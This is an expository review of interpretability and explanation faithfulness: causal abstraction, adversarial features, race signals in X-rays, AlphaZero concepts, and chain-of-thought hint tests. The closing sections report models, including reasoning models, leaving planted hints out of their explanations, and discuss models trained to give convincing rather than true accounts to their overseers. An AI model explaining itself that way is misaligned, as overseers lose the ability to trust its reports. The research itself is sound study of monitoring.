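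A small case shows how large that obstacle is (the arithmetic is the author's, not the paper's). A state of 16 bits, the size of a single activation entry in many models, has 65,536 possible values and therefore $2^{65{,}536}$ properties. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $100{,}000^{1{,}000}$ forms, or about $2^{16{,}610}$. Even if each of these texts, gibberish included, described a different property, they would cover only about one property in $2^{48{,}926}$. Texts of about 4,000 tokens could cover them all, but for a state of 32 bits, or two entries, they would need about 259 million tokens.

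Almost all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that would be useless to any network. The paper concedes this too, and counts something as a representation only if it tracks a regularity and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation. It applies the same standard to points between familiar concepts. The point halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, for example, is of interest only if the model uses it.

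The counting argument concerns properties that no finite description can pick out. But any feature that a finite network computes has a finite description, consisting of the network's weights and the place where the feature occurs. This description may be far too long to read, though anyone who has the model can point to the weights instead of listing them. So the argument can't show that models use features no description can pick out, and it doesn't address whether people can interpret the features they do pick out. It does undercut any presumption that every property has a short description. Pierucci and colleagues themselves treat whether trained models contain xeno-representations as an empirical question.

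### When a coarse description is faithful

Under the theory of causal abstraction, a description of a network can be faithful even if it leaves out most of the network's workings. Roughly, the description is faithful if intervening on its variables gives the same results as making the corresponding interventions on the network.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Someone might describe the network as first adding $x$ and $y$, storing the result at a particular location, and then adding $z$. To test this description, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at that location, and pastes it in while running the network on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds $x + y$, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The description holds up if it gives the same output as the network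 for every pair of inputs, and if a similar test succeeds for the location that is supposed to hold $z$.

This test is called an interchange intervention. It is stricter than training a second model, called a probe, to read $x + y$ from the activations, because a probe can succeed even if the network never uses that sum.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on models that judge the logical relation between two sentences, using sentences with several quantifiers and negations. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88 per cent of the test cases right, and its internal computation partly matched a step-by-step logical procedure. A model with an older design got 46 per cent right and showed no such match.

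Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the coarse description and $i$ is an intervention on the network. "Solve" gives the values that all the variables take after the intervention. The function $\omega$ translates the intervention into the coarse description's terms, and $\tau$ does the same for the network's state. The equation therefore requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the coarse description.

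The coarse description can simplify the network by ignoring some variables, merging several into one, or merging several values of one variable. None of these operations requires the variables to have names in ordinary language, so the theory allows a verbal account to be true of unnamed parts.

In the toy model, one can merge the values of $u$ into three levels:

- If $u$ is above 0.625, it is high, and the model flags the comment with or without an insult.
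- If $u$ is above 0.375 but no higher than 0.625, it is medium, and the model flags the comment only if it contains an insult.
- If $u$ is 0.375 or less, it is low, and the model never flags the comment.

This account passes every such test. Suppose an experimenter removes the insult from the borderline comment and copies in the strong comment's value of $u$. The account predicts a flag because $u$ is now high, and the model does flag the comment, with a score of 0.72. A faithful explanation for the strong comment would be "An unnamed signal was high, which is enough for a flag with or without an insult." The writer can learn from this that removing the insult would not have helped, which they could not learn from "mostly something I cannot name". The explanation describes the role of $u$ but not what $u$ responds to.

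A description that ignored $u$ altogether would fail. For example, the rule "flag a comment exactly when it contains an insult" makes the wrong prediction when someone removes the insult from the strong comment. Agreement can also be partial, and Geiger and colleagues measure it as the proportion of interchange interventions for which the description and the network give the same output. If $u$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the insult rule is right 62.5 per cent of the time when someone adds or removes an insult, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

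### How a flexible mapping can make any account fit

In the toy model, $u$ is already a separate number. The test is harder in a real network, where the experimenter has to find a mapping between the activations and the variables of the coarse description. Many researchers consider only linear mappings, which tie each variable to fixed directions in activation space. Geiger and colleagues leave this restriction out of their theory because it might rule out meaningful structure that a network encodes in some other way.

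Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction the test becomes empty. Given an arbitrarily complex mapping, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided that four further assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be arranged in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
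- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to find room for each step of the algorithm, in the right order.

The reason is roughly that an activation that preserves the whole input contains enough information to compute any intermediate step of any algorithm. A sufficiently complex mapping can compute these steps itself, then select an activation that makes the network give the required output. The algorithm is then in the mapping, and the network need not contain anything like it.

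Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose one. With a complex mapping, the algorithm matched language models perfectly under intervention, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. It also matched small trained models that could not do the task, though less closely.

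With a linear mapping, the match was close only in the fully trained model, and it improved over training much as the model's own performance did. This gives some reason to prefer linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Using only linear mappings would also miss anything a network encodes non-linearly. The dilemma is that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

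Testing on new cases helps. The complex mapping performed badly when the test sentences contained names that were not in the sentences used to fit it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues consider generalisation crucial for this reason, though their mappings did work on unseen examples in other experiments.

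A false verbal explanation could be accepted as true. Someone convinced that the moderation model relies on sarcasm might search until they found a complicated mapping from the activations to a variable that behaves as sarcasm should. The risk is probably greater for an unnamed feature $u$, because the mapping may be the only thing that determines its value, whereas people can judge independently whether a comment is sarcastic. An explanation such as "an unnamed signal was high" therefore needs a mapping that is fixed in advance, works on new comments and fails on an untrained network.

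### What a model knows and its overseers cannot learn

Even if a true explanation exists, training may not lead the model to give it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has discussed this problem under the name "inaccessible information". *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a post about his idea, defines the term roughly as any information a model has that an outside agent cannot reliably learn.

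Suppose raters train the moderation model to explain its flags by rewarding explanations they find convincing. For the strong comment, they will probably prefer "because of the insult" to any mention of an unnamed signal. In the post's example, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true reason is that he refuses it every third day, but "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds better. The raters can't correct the mistake if they can neither check the explanation directly nor build a model they trust to check it.

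According to the post, giving convincing explanations may also be simpler to learn than giving true ones. A powerful model can already predict what people find plausible, but to explain itself truthfully it must also learn to translate its internal information into human terms.

A model might also have information that does not fit human categories. Asked why Alice is coughing, it might answer "Alice is sick" because a person would say that, even though the real cause is something people have no concept of. The post suggests a better answer, which attributes her illness to "uninterpretable N" and adds that N will confound the usual diagnosis. Like the three-level account of $u$, this answer uses a placeholder for the cause and plainly describes what it does. According to the post, Christiano argues that leaving the rest untranslated may do no further harm to alignment, provided that people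 can still understand the consequences and the system remains competitive with others.

A commenter on the post objected that examples like this one cheat by naming the thing that is supposed to have no name. The post's uninterpretable cause is "exotic nanobots", which readers of science fiction can picture. The toy model has the same weakness, since its formula presents $u$ as a single number with a known weight, whereas people studying a trained network may not even know that there is a feature to represent with a symbol.

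### Coining words for model concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and models should develop new words for concepts they don't share. Even where a long description in existing words would be enough, a single word is easier to combine with others. If English had no word for "house" and speakers had to describe one each time, they would find it hard to form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

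A new word is also a warning not to assume too much. Researchers found a neuron that seemed to track sentiment in text. Hewitt and colleagues would call the network's concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out. A similar label for $u$ would keep people from mistakenly calling it sarcasm.

The paper acknowledges that naming a concept doesn't amount to understanding it. A successful new word has to refer to something its users can grasp. New words also don't solve the problem of faithfulness. Hewitt and colleagues judge a word by whether people can communicate something useful with it, for example by getting the model to do what they want.

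Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, they had the language model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for whatever distinguished the answers it scored highest. Asking for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense produced an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asking for "extremely not" good ones. The second request could produce a refusal, which Gemma often scored lowest.

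Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for a model on examples of seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, incorrect or very short ones. They then asked the model to define each word in English, and replaced the word in the prompt with its definition. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its default to that of the training examples, and the definitions moved it 83 per cent.

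The model's definitions varied in quality. One word stood for answers that used "like" unusually often. The word itself reproduced the full effect, but the model's definition reproduced only 32 per cent of it. English can describe this concept in a few words, so the failure was in the model's report.

The model's definitions can also mislead people even when they work for models. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym of the word for one-sentence answers. The request "give me a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. This intervention confirmed that "lack" affects these models much as a request for brevity would, but few English speakers would guess that from the word.

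Most of the concepts in these experiments were human ones, so the results don't show that a model could define a concept that people lack. The new words also stood for kinds of answer, and a word that makes a model produce a certain kind of answer need not match any feature behind its past judgements. To make a word for $u$, researchers would have to train it on comments that differ in $u$ and check that it tracks $u$ under intervention. The model could then use the word to explain a flag, but the explanation would mean little to people who hadn't learned the word. They could learn it from examples, and researchers could test them by asking them to pick out new comments with a high $u$, including ones where judging by sarcasm would give the wrong answer.

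## Image classifiers and game engines that rely on features people cannot name

The unnamed feature in the moderation model was hypothetical, but image classifiers provide real cases. Someone can change the pixels of a dog photograph too slightly for people to notice, yet enough that a network that labelled the original "dog" labels the new version "cat". Earlier work tended to treat these images, called adversarial examples, as accidents of high-dimensional data or limited training sets. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes affect something that does help to tell dogs from cats, even though people can't see it.

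### A training set whose labels look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues count as a feature any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. Suppose there are two classes, coded $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Slightly simplified, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this still holds after an adversary makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

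$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition, usefulness, but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor ears and tails over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

To find out whether non-robust features can support classification without help from visible ones, they built a training set as follows:

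1. Take an ordinary photograph, for example of a dog.
2. Choose a target class, for example "cat".
3. Adjust the pixels very slightly until a standard classifier labels the photograph "cat".
4. Add the photograph to the new training set with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.

In one version, the researchers chose the target class at random, so what people see in a picture barely predicts its label. In another, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". The visible shapes predict the labels in that training set, but a classifier that relied on them would get ordinary photographs wrong. The researchers trained new classifiers on each version and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

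| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed-rule target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The alterations may contain traces of visible shapes, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that these traces produce a small amount of accuracy in the random version. They are less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because there the visible shapes point to the wrong class.

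Other network designs use these features too. When the researchers trained five designs on the fixed-rule images, the ones that learned the most from them were also the ones most often fooled by alterations made for the original network.

Later papers have narrowed the finding. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people could name what these features respond to, though perhaps not exactly how the network measures it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a harder test of whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, which is whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates alterations that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial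 bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Fooling a classifier is therefore not enough to show that it uses a hidden feature. The evidence for hidden features is the accuracy of the newly trained classifiers.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful. That holds for complete explanations, but an incomplete one, such as "the ears, and a pattern too faint for you to see", could still be true of a classifier that uses both.

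### Race in medical images

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, researchers added the invisible signal to the pictures. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found such a signal in unaltered hospital images. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than a biological category. Radiologists generally think this cannot be done from an X-ray.

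The main data were three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images. The researchers measured how well models predicted race using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient from a given racial group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On new patients from the same collection, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. Models trained on one collection and tested on another still reached 0.91 to 0.98. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

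The team then looked for the source of the signal. In some controls, they gave a simpler model only the suspected cause, and in others they removed something from the image.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Disease labels only | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
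| X-ray with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |

Filtering the images didn't isolate the signal either. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The models still performed well after considerable filtering of either kind, even on some high-pass images so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, a single square from a three-by-three grid worked almost as well as the whole image.

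Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not identify any specific image feature responsible for the result. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which suggests that disease matters more than their other controls imply. Balancing the data may also have left fewer images to train on, which could explain some of the drop.

Since then, researchers have explained part of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray using pixel intensity counts*, tested whether shades of grey carry it, using 298,827 chest X-rays with the structure of each image removed. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), a histogram of grey levels is enough to identify race, and technical settings such as the patient's position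 relative to the machine contribute heavily. The 2022 team had found no signal in average brightness, so the information seems to lie in how brightness is distributed. That description is in plain English, but it leaves out how much each shade counts. A full list of weights would be accurate but of little use to a radiologist, partly because of its length.

*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients, and applied the system to images that the classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian. The system described the two sets as strikingly different in how normal the images looked, and the paper attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. But a true description of the difference might still miss what the classifier used,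 just as sarcasm accompanied $u$ without affecting the score. To find out, researchers would have to remove the described difference and see whether the predictions changed.

The answer may also vary with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that AI could not predict race from heart ultrasound with similar accuracy, and that its limited success seemed to depend on known confounders.

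All of these networks learned to predict race because researchers trained them to. A network trained to diagnose disease might carry the same information without using it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* found about as much racial information in networks trained to detect a single disease as in one trained on everyday photographs, and concludes that the diagnostic networks had learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. *Drop the shortcuts*, however, reports that diagnostic models can exploit demographic features and can perform unequally as a result. "The model used the patient's race" could therefore be true of one diagnostic system and false of another, even if researchers could extract race from the activations of both.

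### What a heat map shows

The usual way to explain an image classifier's judgement is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered. The simplest kind starts with the score the network gives the image for a class, such as "dog". One then works backwards through the network to compute, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map colours each pixel by the size of that number, ignoring its sign.

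A popular variant, Grad-CAM, works at a late layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Grad-CAM gives channel $k$ a weight $w_k$, the average rate at which the class score changes with that channel's entries. It then adds up the weighted channels at each place and discards negative totals:

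$$H(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k\,A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

Here $A_k(i,j)$ is the strength of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. Stretching $H$ to the size of the image gives the map.

Summing the weighted channels loses the information that an explanation in words would need. If two channels have weights 0.5 and 0.3, strengths of 0.8 and 0 at one place give 0.4, and strengths of 0.2 and 1 at another also give 0.4. The map colours the two places identically, although the network responded mostly to a different pattern at each. A reader who sees a bright patch over a rib will probably assume that the rib mattered, but the network may have responded to the grain of the image there.

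Heat maps of the chest X-rays did not locate the signal, since no region consistently drove the predictions. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above, so the rest of the image still contained some of the signal.

Maps were more informative for heart scans. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Grad-CAM highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts when networks predicted race from magnetic resonance images. Lee (2025), in *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans*, puts the accuracy at up to 96 per cent. As a check, the researchers altered the images. Accuracy stayed high when they removed the heart and fell when they cropped tightly around it. The explanation that the networks relied mostly on something outside the heart is therefore well supported. Saying that they relied on the fat under the skin would need more evidence,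 because the area outside the heart contains other things too.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that heat maps explain individual decisions but don't easily reveal a concept that recurs across many inputs.

### Tests that start from a named concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) asks whether a named concept affects a class score. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's label "zebra", a researcher would:

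1. Collect images with stripes and a set of random images.
2. Record the activations of one layer for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, on the striped side, is the concept vector $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute the gradient $g$ of the "zebra" score with respect to that layer's activation.
5. Multiply $g$ and $v$ entry by entry and add the products. A positive sum means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.

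The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sum, so if 80 of 100 have one, the score is 0.8. Researchers repeat the test with random images in place of the striped ones, because an arbitrary direction can get a high score by chance.

A TCAV result is closer to language than a heat map is, since it has the form "stripes raise the zebra score". But the researcher has to supply the concept. Someone studying the chest X-rays could test bone density or body fat, and a low score for each would still not identify the actual signal. Pierucci and colleagues point out that Network Dissection also depends on concepts supplied by people, since it compares the units of a network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, materials and colours.

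A high score can also be misleading. If most of the example comments for "sarcasm" also had a high $u$, the linear classifier would probably find a direction that mixes the two. Sarcasm could then score highly because of an effect that $u$ caused. Schut and colleagues note that different sets of example images can give inconsistent results.

### Named concepts as a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network predicts a score for each named concept on a list that people have chosen, and the second part computes the label from those scores alone. For example, a moderation model might score each comment for "insult" and "threat" and use only those two scores to determine whether to flag it. An explanation in terms of the two concepts therefore seems guaranteed to be faithful.

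That guarantee fails if a concept score contains information beyond the concept itself. Suppose the first part gives comments that contain an insult a score of 0.99 when $u$ is high and 0.91 when it is low. Both scores look like a confident "yes", but the second part can learn to flag only comments that score above 0.95. The flag then depends on $u$, even though no concept on the list covers it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) describes this problem, which researchers call leakage. Schut and colleagues cite the paper when discussing the difficulty of matching a model's concepts to human ones.

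Ordinary training can favour leakage. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, scoring a real insult at 0.91 instead of 0.99 raises the penalty from 0.01 to 0.09. Training will still favour the lower score if it reduces the penalty for predicting the flag by more than the extra 0.08. Scores can also hold more hidden information than yes-or-no answers, since two scores with two decimal places allow 10,201 combinations, compared with four for two yes-or-no answers.

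Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the second part closes this channel, but it reduces accuracy if the listed concepts don't contain enough information for the task. Even with rounding, the network can still give a wrong answer about a concept when that helps it predict the label. To check the explanation, an experimenter would have to vary $u$ in comments that all contain an insult and see whether the flag changes.

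### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these methods require people to recognise a feature before they can explain it. The chess engine AlphaZero can be used to test whether people can learn to recognise one. It learned by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

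They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in AlphaZero's activations. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for the sparsest $v$ (roughly, the one with the fewest non-zero entries) that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

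where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ steps of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation after $t$ steps of a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. To concentrate on advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of the directions were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's test positions. They trained it on some example positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. Students learned much faster from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

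The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on grandmasters' games. They kept the direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's own games always rebuilt it better, which removed a further 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied the surviving concepts. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

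| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because changes in this pattern imply an error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the error, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

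In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would have had a losing position. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called the idea in another of its puzzles "not natural".

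Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive ends, often by improving the placement of pieces. They warn that this description may not fully capture the concept, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common. A chess player would understand the description but still struggle to identify another position that fits it.

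The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who trained on random AlphaZero positions. The improvement might therefore come partly from learning to expect strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think it is less likely with players this experienced. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. The inequalities don't guarantee that a direction produced AlphaZero's choice, since the value along that direction could rise over the preferred line of play without influencing the choice.

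The result still makes it doubtful that "no human concept" is always permanent. It is weaker evidence of how often people could acquire the missing concept, because the filters selected directions that another network could learn quickly, and the players being taught were among the best in the world. Chess is also a favourable case because every piece is in plain view, so a grandmaster lacks only the habit of grouping certain positions together. With the altered dog photographs, people can't see the difference, and more examples wouldn't help unless someone first found a way to make it visible.

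## Tests that change the input and check what the explanation mentions

The image classifiers and the chess engine gave no reasons of their own, so researchers had to explain them from outside. A language model can write a reason beside its judgement, and an experimenter can check that reason without looking inside the model. For the moderation model, the check would go like this:

1. Run the model on a comment and record its label.
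2. Change one thing, for example by adding the line "A senior moderator thinks this is abusive".
3. Run the model again. If the label switches from "acceptable" to "abusive", the added line made the difference.
4. Read the explanation of the new label and see whether it mentions the senior moderator.

If the explanation mentions only the comment's rude tone, it has left out something the label depended on. Experimenters usually turn off random word sampling for these tests so that the label is less likely to change by chance.

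### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted hints in the prompt, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. These explanations were chains of thought, in which a model works through a question in writing before it answers. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the answer.

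In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often, they still mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

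Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The models mentioned between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the hints that influenced them. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final answers tend to be short, and a chain of thought may contain the keyword only because the model considered the hint and dismissed it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

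These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young reviews, gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Newer models also follow planted hints less often, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In a summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that ignores planted hints may still omit other influences from its explanations, but the test can no longer detect those omissions.

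Some ways of scoring the test hide this problem. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that counts a failure only when an edit changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. If 5 out of 100 edits change the answer and none of those 5 explanations mentions the edit, the score is still 0.95. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the edit when the answer changes, which would be 0% in this example.

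### Mentions that track influence

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues published another such test in 2023, which inserts a random word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation contains that word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that a model could pass every time by copying the whole input into its explanation. The test also treats influence as all or nothing, because it counts a word only if the answer changes. A word that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent is counted, but one that raises it from 1 to 49 may not be.

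Siegel and colleagues measure influence instead by how much probability the inserted word moves between the possible answers:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion. If a word raises the probability of "abusive" from 0.3 to 0.8, the probability of "acceptable" falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and the influence is half of 0.5 + 0.5, or 0.5. In one example, Llama 2 70B judged whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. It first explained that they could be scrawny or not. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", the probabilities shifted by 0.7, and the explanation became "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

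The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. Copying the input into the explanation no longer raises the score, because the explanation then mentions influential and irrelevant words equally often. The two scores can rank tasks differently, as in these results for Llama 2 70B, which explained each answer after giving it.

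| Task | Influential words missing from the explanation | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The correlation shows that the explanations for the multiple-choice questions give almost no information about which words mattered, probably because they repeat so much of the question. Yet these explanations look the most faithful on the first score.

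*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, simplified the measure by recording only whether each insertion changed the answer. Suppose 50 insertions change the answer and 50 don't. If the explanations mention 40 of the words in each group, the correlation is 0. If they mention 40 of the influential words and 10 of the others, it is 0.6. The study tested 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, and larger models generally scored higher. Models trained to follow instructions had no clear advantage over models that imitated explanations written by people. Much of the difference came from length, because longer explanations mentioned more words from both groups.

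These tests check whether a word appears in the explanation, but not what the explanation claims about it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation would pass if it contained the right words.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava object to hint tests on the grounds that an explanation can omit a hint and still be true. To support this, they first gave three small models three types of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought did not mention the hint, whatever the model, task or type of hint. They then ran other tests on these chains of thought.

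One test replaced the model's whole chain of reasoning with three dots, and counted the chain as having mattered if the answer changed. The answer changed for more than 20 per cent of the chains in many settings, and for 60 per cent in the most favourable one. Another test altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning, then checked whether its direct answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains that the researchers could test contained a step that changed the direct answer when unlearned.

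Both tests show that the explanation's content had some connection to the answer, but a misleading argument can also affect the answer that follows it. In the first test, however, nearly all the answers from two larger models given the metadata hint stayed the same when the dots replaced the reasoning, except for one model on one dataset. Where the answers stayed the same, the reasons in the chain don't seem to have affected them.

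Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis addresses the objection more directly. It separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the chain of thought from the part that bypasses it. Let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ the original question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the chains that the model writes for each:

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\,] \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\,]$$

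For example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the chain of thought written without it raises the probability to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.25. Leaving out the hint but using the chain written with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30.

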